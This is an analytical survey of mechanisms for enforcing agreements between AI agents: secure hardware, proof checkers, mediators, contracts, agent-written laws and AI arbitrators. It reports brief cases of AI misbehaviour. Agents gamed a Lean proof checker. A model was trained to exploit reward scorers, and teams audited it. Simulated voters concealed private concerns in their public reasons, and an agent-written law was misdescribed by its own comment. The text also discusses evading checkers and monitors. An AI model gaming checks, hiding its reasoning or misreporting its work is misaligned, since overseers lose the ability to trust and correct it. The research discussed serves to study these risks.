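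These results are encouraging for short programs, but newer models may be better at both hiding tricks and finding them. A language model's own behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers that nobody can read the way they read ordinary code, so the model would have to let a short program choose its move and convince others that the program really made the choice.

### Hardware that holds an agent to its program

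An agent could show its partner one program and run another. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes hardware meant to prevent this, called a trusted execution environment. It is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change. The hardware can also issue a signed statement identifying the program inside, which outsiders check before sending the program money or secrets. This check, called remote attestation, also lets the parties to a proof-carrying contract confirm which version of the Airlock is running. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the protection reduces performance by at most 7 percent, so a whole language model can run inside.

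Schlegel and Sun use this hardware to enforce a promise to forget, which people can't reliably keep. A buyer of information wants to see it before paying, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. An AI agent could read the information inside the protected environment and either buy it or have the memory erased, so the seller would risk much less by showing it.

In the paper's example, a spy wants to sell a list of names to the KGB, and there is a pill that makes people forget. The KGB pays first, perhaps through an intermediary. If it dislikes the list, it takes the pill and gets its money back. The pill keeps the KGB from using a list it hasn't paid for, but somebody still has to handle the money.

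Forgetting can also help one side at the other's expense. In another of their examples, a shop sells the same product to one customer on two days, and the most he would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. A shop that remembers him charges 30 on the first day and, if he bought, 60 on the second. He knows this, so he sometimes refuses a price he would otherwise accept, and the shop earns 45 on average. If the shop can commit to forgetting him, it charges 50 each day and earns 50 on average. But the customer's average gain falls from 32.5 to 25, so he loses more than the shop gains.

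All this assumes that the hardware is secure. Researchers have shown that attackers can extract secrets from protected environments by measuring timing or watching patterns of memory use. An attacker who obtained the keys used to sign the statements could falsely claim to be running any program. Users must also trust the chip's maker, which vouches that the hardware is genuine.

### Who is left to trust

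None of these methods removes the third party completely. Tennenholtz runs both players' programs on a shared computer and accepts that "one may view the computer as a mediator". He adds that this computer need not carry out the moves the programs output. If it doesn't, something else has to make sure that a player whose program outputs "cooperate" actually cooperates.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* calls the Airlock's operator "a third party they both trust" in one passage, but in another it says anyone can run the Airlock because the parties check "what runs, not who runs it". The second description is right about bribery if the hardware is sound, because an operator who can't change the software can't sell approval of a false proof. But he can still switch off the machine, which would leave the agency's claim unanswered and might leave the fee stuck inside.

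Somebody also wrote the proof checker, and people and agents look for ways around it. The paper cites agents that cheated a Lean submission system by changing the notation so that a hard statement became trivial. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a script that compares submitted Lean proofs with their specifications to guard against extra assumptions, tampering with the environment and faulty proof tools. Contracts that pay bounties for theorems already use the script. Running several independent checkers is safer, because a false proof then has to pass all of them.

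The parties can examine a checker before they sign, which they can't do with a judge's future decisions. This makes a single case harder to corrupt. But a hidden flaw in a popular checker or chip could affect thousands of contracts at once, and the reward for finding it would grow with the amount of money in those contracts.

AI agents could write much of this software and prove that it works as intended, but the chips, bank accounts, hotels and consulates would still belong to people and their institutions. Such an enforcer would be most independent when the deal involved only things on its own computers, such as data or access to a program.

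### Spending limits and reasonable effort

How well the Airlock can enforce a term depends on how much of it passes through the Airlock's own records. The terms in the travel contract range from easy to hard to enforce. The contract leaves out a duty to make a reasonable effort, which people would often include.

| Term | What the Airlock can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 2,000 euros | The limits in its ledger | Whether the payment provider respects them |
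| Send the passport only to the consulate | The recipient of every copy it sends | What the consulate does with it |
| Book a room for each night | Whether the confirmation is authentic and still valid | Whether the hotel will honour it |
| Choose a good hotel | Whether the recorded rating is at least 7 | Whether the family will like it |
| Make a reasonable effort | Only results or steps the contract spells out | Whether the agency did its best |

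To assess the hotel's quality, the contract names an expert, an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. A human reviewer could do the same job. The expert's answer counts as the truth, so the contract still has a judge, but the judge decides only a narrow question that both sides agreed on in advance.

Nobody can outvote this judge by buying tokens, but the agency can try to mislead it with flattering photos. If the model is publicly available, the agency could practise on its own copy until it found photos that scored a 7. The paper recommends testing the model on misleading examples, specifying what evidence it sees and limiting repeated requests for a better rating.

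The travel contract pays for a result, as Schelling's employer does with his salesman, so nobody has to judge the agency's effort. But this makes the agency bear the risk of bad luck. If the consulate refuses the visa, the agency loses its fee even if it did everything right. If that happens one time in five, an agency that needs 300 euros per trip on average must charge the family 375, because the software can't distinguish bad luck from bad work.

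## Experiments with AI agents under contracts, mediators and rules of their own

The travel agency's agent in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is hypothetical, but researchers have let language models use simpler enforcers in games. In some of these experiments, the models also design the enforcer or write the laws it applies.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They told language models to maximise their own points and had them play in every possible combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. The models, all since replaced by stronger ones, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

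### Four games

Each game tempts players to take more for themselves at the group's expense.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally. Each gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
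- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns 2 more than the lower price and the other earns 2 less than it, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2.
- The trust game resembles the loan of 100. An investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

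With nothing to enforce cooperation, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time in most games and lost points to the others.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in four ways. Under repetition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met new, randomly chosen partners each round and saw a record of what those partners had recently done. A fuller version of the record also covered the partners' earlier partners. Players could instead use a mediator, a third party that makes their moves for them by a rule everybody knows, or sign a contract that made payments depend on each player's move.

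### A mediator in numbers

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can let a mediator choose their move. The mediator will cooperate for both players if both use it, and will defect for the one who uses it if the other doesn't.

If B uses the mediator, A gets 2 by using it too, but only 1 by staying out and defecting, because the mediator then defects for B. If B stays out, the mediator defects for A, as she would have done anyway. So A never loses by using the mediator, and neither does B. When both use it, each gets 2, even though they may never meet again and nobody else hears what they did.

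The mediator has to defect when only one player uses it. If it always cooperated, A could stay out, defect and take 3, while B, who used the mediator, got 0. One of the sample prompts in *CoopEval* presents a mediator with this fault as the winner of the players' vote.

A contract can achieve the same result with money. Suppose a defector must pay the other player 2. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

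Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation between rational players, though repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't predict what real models will do.

### What the models did

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation each model captured, averaged over the four games. A score of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 100 is what they get if everyone cooperates. A model can score below 0 if others exploit it, or above 100 if it profits from contract payments or from other players' cooperation.

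| | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 7 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 14 | −13 | 9 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
| Reputation, short record | 32 | 38 | 28 | 20 | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Reputation, full record | 23 | 27 | 15 | 9 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| Mediator | 70 | 86 | 87 | 85 | 76 | 24 | 58 |
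| Contract | 80 | 56 | 106 | 114 | 83 | 45 | 78 |

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though every player received an accurate and immediate record of its partner's conduct. The models made poor use of this record. They defected at least 80 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the last round, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all. The trust game was an exception, in which the short record secured about two thirds of the possible gain, compared with only 4 percent in the traveller's dilemma.

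The models also didn't respond to the future as the borrower in the loan game does. In the prisoner's dilemma with the short record, their average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent, although a more valuable future should have made them more honest. These results count against the idea that a shared record of past conduct would be enough to keep AI agents honest, at least for this generation of models.

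Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that handing its move to the mediator was the best choice, but then chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

Such mistakes may matter less over time. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned most, repetition, mediators and contracts each produced at least 99 percent of the possible gain. Without enforcement, the same switching eliminated the models that still cooperated.

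### How the agents chose an enforcer

The mediators and contracts came from the players themselves, which makes this part of *CoopEval* the closest test so far of whether agents can create an enforcer. Each game went through these steps:

1. Every player proposes a mediator by stating which move it will make for each possible number of users. For a contract, the player states what each move will cost or earn.
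2. The players see all the proposals and approve as many as they like.
3. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and chance breaks ties.
4. Each player decides whether to use the winning mediator. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

The prisoner's dilemma has only four possible mediators, one of which makes cooperation stable, so a random guess would succeed a quarter of the time. The models succeeded 80 to 89 percent of the time in that game and the trust game, and about a fifth less often in the other two. Their contracts made cooperating the best choice, whatever the others did, in 94 percent of public goods games and 81 percent of prisoner's dilemmas.

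The models could also recognise a good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. A group therefore often needed only one competent designer, which is encouraging for groups that mix strong and weak agents.

But the players, unlike the cotton merchants and mills, had little to disagree about, because full cooperation gives everyone the same number of points in all four games. Contracts still allowed some unequal results. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game under contracts, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, although its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

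Rules can favour one side even when everyone follows them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had the same models trade at the same costs and values under five sets of market rules. Buyers took 84 percent of the gains when sellers posted the prices, and 14 percent when buyers posted them. The rules also affected the total gain, as traders captured 56 percent of what was available when they bargained in pairs and 89 percent when a central system matched their bids. An agent that understood such effects could propose an honest enforcer whose rules favoured its own side.

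### Laws for a shrinking lake

Writing a law is much harder than filling in a mediator's moves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents, all running on the same model, share a fishing lake for 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round. If it catches less, it draws on its savings, and when these run out it starves and leaves the game permanently. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100 tons, the agents can catch 50 tons a round indefinitely, and they need only 35.

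After fishing, the agents talk and can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, fine agents who exceed the limit, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or expel a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones for repair. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the software applies the law every round until the agents repeal it, and no agent can hide fish or ignore an expulsion.

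Rehm ran this game, called GovSim-SelfGovern, with eight models. In the main runs, they made 2,171 proposals and passed about a quarter. Nearly half the proposals were catch limits, of which 35 percent passed. Another 30 percent were welfare measures such as transfers, and 23 percent of those passed. Seventeen percent named a player to be expelled immediately, and fewer than 2 percent of these passed.

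When fish were plentiful, the ability to make laws raised the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent. The result is promising but inconclusive, because there were only 40 runs of each kind and the difference is not statistically significant after Rehm's correction for multiple comparisons.

Laws did not help when the lake shrank. In one version, its capacity fell to 65, which could feed everyone only if the agents saved early, and 5 percent of runs avoided starvation with or without laws. In the harshest version, the capacity fell to 56, which allowed a catch of 28 a round, enough to feed exactly four agents. One run in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did without them.

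The agents could have saved four members by expelling one early, and they often drafted expulsion laws. Rehm blames the voters for rejecting these laws, but the voters may have had good reason to object, because 91 of the 118 laws that named victims in the harshest version would have expelled at least two agents at once.

In the one successful run, the agents passed a law that expelled four of the five, including its author. A comment in the program described the method as a "fair lottery", but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had started together, so it probably kept whoever came first on the list. The software enforced the law perfectly, but the law differed from its author's description, and the voters had not seen the program itself.

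Two changes to the harshest version each raised the success rate to 27.5 percent. One let the models reason for longer, and all eleven successful runs involved expulsions. The other gave the agents a treasury of 100, enough to cover the shortfall of 7 a round for the whole game, and ten of the eleven successful runs kept all five agents. The agents seem to have found it much easier to agree on sharing a reserve than on whom to expel.

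### Choosing who leaves

Rehm then tested the voters separately by showing them one fixed law that expelled a named agent. Under the worst shortage, 34 percent of voters accepted their own expulsion. That share rose to 91 percent after a note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5 percent after a note that told them to put their own survival first. The note about duty is a short paragraph that praises sacrifice and promises a reward, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit, although his summary attributes the difference to a single sentence.

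The note about duty made voters only slightly more willing to expel another agent, while the note about self-interest raised that willingness by 13 percentage points. A note saying that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning cut support for expelling another agent by 28 points, while telling voters that the expelled agent would not survive long cut it by only 10 points.

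In another test, Rehm took a law from one of the games and changed when it would expel somebody. Only 8 percent of voters approved it when the ballot named a victim who would leave immediately, but 55 percent approved it when the ballot named nobody and the expulsion would come in a later crisis. Two thirds of voters mentioned the later expulsion when explaining their votes, so most had not overlooked it.

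A follow-up tested the effect of the delay separately from the effect of leaving the victim unnamed. Immediately expelling one unnamed agent won 15 percent support, so the delay seems to have mattered more. Support for a delayed expulsion fell by 39 points when the voter was named as the future victim, but by about 5 points when another agent was named.

This could help agents create an enforcer, because they could agree on penalties before anyone knows who will break the rules. Software could then apply a penalty that the members would be unwilling to vote for after a violation. But the same tendency could help somebody slip in a clause that later harms a particular member. The results also suggest that whoever writes the ballot would have considerable influence over the enforcer.

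### A court that favours the company

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a biased legal system, unlike the fishery's software, which applies the same rules to everyone. The simulation covers four months in an isolated town with a company and three workers. The company wants profit, while the workers want money, shorter hours, better hourly pay and safer conditions. They can negotiate, sue, protest or damage property. Language models play the company and workers, write the laws, judge the cases and set the penalties.

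Wang and colleagues ran each version six times. Average worker welfare, on the experiment's own scale, was 59 without laws and 68 when the town could develop them from nothing. In the town without laws, workers won some early concessions by protesting, but the company then tried to split them by offering bonuses to individuals. After seven of its eight attempts, fewer than two workers continued to protest. Dixit's predatory ruler breaks traders' boycotts in the same way.

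In the corrupt version, any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70 percent chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7, while the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. The workers turned to protest and sabotage, and the biased lawmakers then passed rules against both. The company lengthened working hours and spent less on safety, now with legal protection.

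In the loan game, a 70 percent chance of reversal would cut the expected penalty from 120 to 36, so a court would have to set the penalty at 400 to remove the borrower's gain from cheating. This calculation understates the harm in the simulated town, because the company there could also use the court against its victims.

Making the court harder to use also lowered workers' average welfare, from 75 to 70 when a lawsuit cost them a fee and counted as absence from work. Wang and colleagues also report that workers behaved more aggressively when they saw the law as weak or opaque. But their main experiments changed the court's bias and the cost of suing, not how much the court disclosed, so the evidence about opacity is weaker.

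Beliefs about enforcement also affected behaviour in a separate test, in which simulated people had a chance to steal, assault someone or take part in the sex trade. They chose to break the law much more often when the researchers told them that people rarely got into trouble, and none did so when they expected serious consequences.

The experiment with the company was small, and welfare varied a lot between runs. One model, DeepSeek-Chat, made the decisions for both sides and for the legal system. Its decisions may partly reflect familiar stories about greedy employers and corrupt judges, which would make the results less informative about how agents would treat an enforcer that handled their own money.

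### Enforcers that might cheat

The mediator in *CoopEval* always follows its published rule, and the software in Rehm's fishery carries out every law that passes. These experiments therefore test whether agents can design and use an honest enforcer, but they leave out bribery, the problem Milgrom and colleagues could not solve for their private judge.

Suppose B secretly pays the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma to defect for him while cooperating for A. B then gets 3 instead of 2 and A gets 0, so B profits if the bribe is below 1. If A thinks this is more likely than not, she expects less than 1 from using the mediator, so she does better by staying out and defecting, which guarantees her at least 1. A mediator that most agents would use in *CoopEval* might therefore go unused if they doubted its honesty.

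Wang and colleagues include a dishonest court, but they set its bias themselves. The company can't pay for more favourable rulings, and the judge gains nothing by giving them.

In the harshest version, Rehm tested a decision-maker with its own interests by letting one agent, the "dictator", pass laws without a vote. The software also protected it from expulsion. The dictators enacted all 32 expulsion laws proposed, whereas voters had passed 3.4 percent. Overall, 15 percent of runs avoided starvation. With Qwen 3.5 122B, four out of five communities avoided it, but on average fewer than two agents remained at the end. The dictator differed from a corrupt judge because nobody could bribe it and it did not decide who had broken a rule.

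A smaller test by Rehm comes closer to bribery. Voters received a threat, pressure not to criticise a law, or an offer of a reward for keeping quiet. None of these clearly changed their votes in 672 ballots. This is weak evidence of honesty, because the reward was for silence, not a particular vote.

In the same test, voters were asked to record any ethical concern privately and to give a public reason for their vote. Under severe shortage, the share who reported a concern privately but used no moral language in public rose by 19 percentage points with longer reasoning. Rehm measured this by searching for keywords, so the result doesn't prove that voters meant to hide anything. But it suggests that an AI judge's published reasons could leave out some of what the judge considered.

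In two other experiments, any misconduct would come from within the group. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), language models play institutions such as a treasury or parliament, sometimes with written charters, and a separate model looks for failures of integrity. The program that runs the simulation doesn't introduce corrupt events, so any misconduct must come from the agents. This tests whether AI officials become corrupt, but the officials govern a simulated state rather than work for the two parties to a deal.

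In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents play a game in which they gain by hunting together, but a program secretly reverses some agents' moves. The same model that plays the agents then writes a plausible excuse for the change. Points are based on the moves after reversal, so the other players face hidden saboteurs rather than a record-keeper who lies about what happened.

A small change to *CoopEval* would test bribery directly. The players could pay the mediator a fee, offer it bribes and replace it if they caught it cheating. With an 80 percent chance of another round, a fee of 0.1 per round gives the mediator an expected future income of 0.4, so it should accept a bribe of 0.5. B would pay up to 1, so the mediator would need a fee of at least 0.25 per round to resist. The players could afford that, because full cooperation gains them a combined 2 per round.

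## An arbitrator built jointly by AI systems

Outside an experiment such as *CoopEval*, AI systems would have to build the enforcer as well as choose its rules, and then decide whether to believe it. In Leskelä's proposal, several systems that can't read one another's intentions pool their resources to build a more capable system. This new system examines anyone who makes a promise and tells the other side whether the promise is sincere.

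She calls this system an arbitrator. It gives its verdict before the deal begins and does not have to punish anyone, whereas the cotton and diamond arbitrators decided who had broken a deal.

### Why the systems would need help

Leskelä thinks that program equilibrium, in which agents read each other's code, fits modern AI poorly. Developers make most of their progress by training systems in large, complex environments, not by working out the principles of thought, and the resulting systems may be as messy inside as a human brain. AI systems produced by very different training might also be worse than people at showing that they are honest, because they would lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted people to cooperate.

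The loan of 100 shows roughly how accurate the arbitrator would have to be. A gains 20 if B repays and loses 100 if he doesn't, so she should lend only if the chance of repayment is at least five in six. If half of all borrowers would repay, she refuses everyone unless she has an arbitrator to tell them apart. An arbitrator that is right at least 83 percent of the time, about honest and dishonest borrowers alike, lets her lend to those it approves. If only one borrower in five would repay, it must be right 95 percent of the time. It must also be more accurate when betrayal does much more harm, as it might in a peace settlement. Suppose half the parties are honest, and peace brings a gain of 20 while betrayal brings a loss of 1,000. The arbitrator must then be right 98 percent of the time.

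The arbitrator has to predict whether B will repay once he is holding 150 and would gain by keeping it. This is harder than detecting a lie on the day of the loan, because B may honestly intend to repay and later change his mind.

The arbitrator can change behaviour without punishing anyone. If B can modify himself, he earns 30 by becoming a borrower who repays, and nothing if he stays as he is. Leskelä similarly suggests that AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read if this brought them more trade. But she warns that a system could first secretly change something in its surroundings, which an inspection of its mind might miss. For instance, B could set up a separate program to empty his account after the loan arrives.

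### Three ways to build it

People could build the arbitrator. AI companies or safety organisations might start the project together to make later cooperation easier, and Leskelä thinks some useful policy steps may already be possible. AI systems could also build it themselves, with each watching the work, if they can communicate and agree that it will benefit them enough. Or a single system that others trust more than most, through some accident of its history, could take on the role in return for security and resources.

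Her argument that the arbitrator would be unbiased applies mainly when several systems build it together. She reasons that if they have similar abilities, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. A single system that builds the arbitrator for its own gain offers no such assurance. It is more like Peppe, the Sicilian go-between in Dixit's model, who sold honest service for as long as it was profitable.

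Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems that want to cooperate with companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain, deal with hidden information and bear the cost of enforcing contracts. A merged company avoids some of these problems but must supervise its managers for as long as it exists. Two AI systems could instead build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they own. They would need to check the new system only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

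Handing assets over to a new, jointly built system removes the two parties to a deal instead of enforcing the deal between them. The handover also creates a commitment problem, since one party could transfer its assets while the other keeps its own. The builders could address this by programming the new system to serve only the party that has transferred its assets, until the other does the same.

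Minds that can't merge could modify themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party to check the change. Dai also saw that the process might stop when only two groups are left, and asked, "who will act as the trusted third party?" Leskelä's arbitrator is a possible answer, because the two groups could build it together, though each would still have to be able to check the other's part of the work.

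### Opaque minds and running costs

Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence would always let the arbitrator understand the systems it examines. No person could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. Researchers have spent years trying to reproduce the behaviour of even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in software, and have mostly failed. She expects the arbitrator to rely partly on a system's origins, its past and small inconsistencies in its conduct.

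The comparison with the worm may be too pessimistic. The worm's wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection, whereas an AI system can hand over an exact copy of itself. The arbitrator could run the copy through thousands of invented situations in which it would gain by cheating, and count how often it cheats. This would reveal a good deal about the system, but much less if it can tell invented situations from real ones.

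Leskelä considers the arbitrator's cost a major weakness. The arbitrator must stay well ahead of systems that keep improving, so it has to keep growing, and the systems that use it have to pay for this. If it costs 10,000 a round and each loan adds 50 in total gains, then to break even it must make possible at least 200 loans a round that lenders would otherwise have refused.

She worries that too few such deals may eventually remain to cover the cost. But she replies that most of the valuable commitments may already be in place by then, so the systems would need the arbitrator only for an unstable early period. That may be true for a single settlement that nobody can undo. It is less convincing for promises that run for years, because a verdict covers a system as it was when it was examined. If systems keep modifying themselves, the arbitrator has to examine them again.

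### Promises and threats

An arbitrator that makes promises believable might also make threats believable. Leskelä thinks it would favour promises, because both sides of a deal want to know that the other is sincere, so both will help with the checking. The target of a threat has no such wish, and can decline to take part if the checking requires their involvement in a long and demanding examination. She compares the extortionist to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill his hostages.

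She makes an exception for simple automatic devices. The Soviet Union presumably built nuclear control systems that sensors alone could trigger, so that retaliation needed little human involvement. Such a device can make a crude threat credible but can't represent the terms of a complicated trade. If AI systems had automatic devices but no arbitrator, they might therefore find it easier to make credible threats than credible deals.

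Leskelä's argument works best if the arbitrator certifies one deal at a time, at the request of everyone involved. A general certificate that a system always does what it announces would be more dangerous, because the system could obtain it for honest trade and later use it to back a threat, without the victim's cooperation. She suggests building in rules against extortion, which most participants should support because extortion destroys value on average. Those rules would not stop promises that harm outsiders, such as the merchant guilds' agreements to keep prices high.

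### A builder with a hidden loyalty

Joint construction protects the builders only if they have similar skills. If one of five systems understands some part of the design much better than the others, it could give the arbitrator a slight bias in its own favour that the rest wouldn't know how to find. Leskelä expects such differences because AI systems will have different histories and areas of expertise. She raises the problem when discussing whether systems can read each other, but it applies equally to an arbitrator they build together.

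Opening the work to more reviewers helps if they have different weaknesses. If each has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden bias, ten independent reviewers would all miss it about 3 percent of the time, while ten with the same weaknesses would all miss it 70 percent of the time, as often as a single reviewer would.

Some experimental evidence suggests that access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a concealed aim of pleasing the automated scorers that developers use in training, even by exploiting the scorers' faults. Four teams who didn't know the aim then looked for anything worrying in the model. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The test was small, with one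 model and four teams, and the researchers were not trying to protect a valuable secret from rivals as capable as themselves. But the result supports giving every builder full access to the arbitrator's training, not just a chance to question the finished system.

Watching the training may still not reveal what the arbitrator will do. Dai's claim that a new system is easier to check seems right for a program whose builders write each line. But the builders of a trained network can check the data and the training procedure and still not understand the result. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) accept that people know less about how to predict and control advanced AI than about how to predict and control one another. They think this could change with enough time and effort, because developers could test an AI system in many simulated situations, including high-stakes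 ones meant to provoke bad behaviour, and might learn to read its thoughts directly.

The builders could test the arbitrator in the same way, by training some systems to break their promises and checking whether it catches them. If it catches all of 100 such systems, the builders can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 3 percent of cheats of that type. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, they would need to test about 3,000 systems and see it catch every one. The test would not show how the arbitrator handles cheats cleverer than any the builders can make. The test could also miss a bias that appears only when one particular builder is a party, so each builder should include dishonest copies of itself.

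The builders could also keep the arbitrator's task narrow. A program that checks formal proofs, as in proof-carrying contracts, is far easier to inspect than one that judges an agent's character. But a proof checker can't determine whether a promise is sincere, so the builders would have to reserve the opaque arbitrator for deals that simpler tools couldn't handle.

### Bias without a conspirator

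Even AI judges that nobody has tampered with may favour some parties. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models compare answers to problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with checkable answers. Models often preferred their own answers, and much of this preference was justified, because stronger models more often had the better answer. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially inclined to prefer its own answer. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

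*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity between models by how much their mistakes overlap. It found that AI judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If the same holds for judgments of honesty, an arbitrator derived from one builder's model could treat that builder too leniently, even if no builder had hidden anything in it.

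Adding judges from other companies may help less than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies.

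Suppose three AI arbitrators each approve a dishonest promise one time in ten, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel approves a dishonest promise 2.8 percent of the time. If half of each arbitrator's errors come from a cause that misleads all three at once, the figure is about 5.8 percent, and adding more arbitrators cannot bring it below 5 percent. Whoever chooses the panel should therefore look for arbitrators that fail on different cases, even if some are slightly less accurate.

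All three studies used questions or tasks whose answers researchers could score. None shows how well a model can tell whether another system will keep a promise.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

A commercial AI arbitrator already exists, though its job is much more modest. The American Arbitration Association began offering it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and later extended it to commercial disputes of the same kind. The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and then refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*.

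Suppose a builder claims that a client owes him for extra work. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes what happens next:

1. Both sides submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and each side confirms or corrects the summary of its own.
3. The AI writes a summary of the whole case with a timeline, on which the parties can comment.
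4. It lists the key issues for a human arbitrator to edit, and then analyses them.
5. It drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes the parties as the first level of human oversight and the arbitrator as the second. The parties are well placed to notice if the AI has misread their evidence. But they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much of the decision is the arbitrator's own. If the arbitrator tends to accept whatever the AI drafts, the human check is weaker than it looks. The share of drafts that arbitrators change substantially would help measure this, but the association's page on the tool doesn't give it.

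As of March 2026, the AI arbitrator had not produced an award, partly because both parties must agree to use it, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The American Arbitration Association advertises decisions 20 to 25 percent faster and savings of at least 35 percent. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* attributes these figures to early testing, and a leaflet by the association (2025) already claimed savings of that size on 8 October 2025, almost four weeks before the launch. The association also told reporters that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. That reduction of 40 to 50 percent is about twice the advertised one. None of these figures measures whether the decisions are right.

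The association has also released a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of reasoning to predict an outcome from one party's submission. It lets people try the technology at little risk, and might persuade some to settle. A party could also use it to reword its case until the prediction improves, much as the travel agency could practise on its own copy of the hotel-rating model.

Courts have started to consider how much of an arbitrator's work a machine may do. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party challenged an award, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors such as invented cases.

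These safeguards depend on people and courts outside the AI. A human arbitrator signs the award, the association has a century-old reputation to protect, and a judge can overturn the result. Leskelä's arbitrator would operate where no outside law is strong enough to provide such safeguards. It would also have to predict future conduct, while the association's tool applies the law to events that have already happened. Even a long record of good construction awards would therefore be weak evidence that her proposal could work.

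### Keeping the arbitrator to its rules

An arbitrator that starts out honest may not stay honest. Finnveden and colleagues consider this problem for institutions run by AGI, which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their examples include an institution that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction. They argue that such an institution could keep to its original purpose for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself.

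The first step is to preserve the rules. Later judges of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters meant. An AI institution could instead store an entire mind that understood the rules when they were new, and ask it about unforeseen cases. Digital error correction would keep the copy exact, and storing copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

An AI system in daily use also has to learn, and learning might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

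- For a difficult decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system and tells it only what it needs to know.
- It briefs several copies in different ways and has them discuss the case, in case one briefing was misleading.
- It regularly resets systems that do routine work to a version it has already tested.
- It lets many systems with slightly different experiences vote, so that random changes in a few of them don't affect the result.

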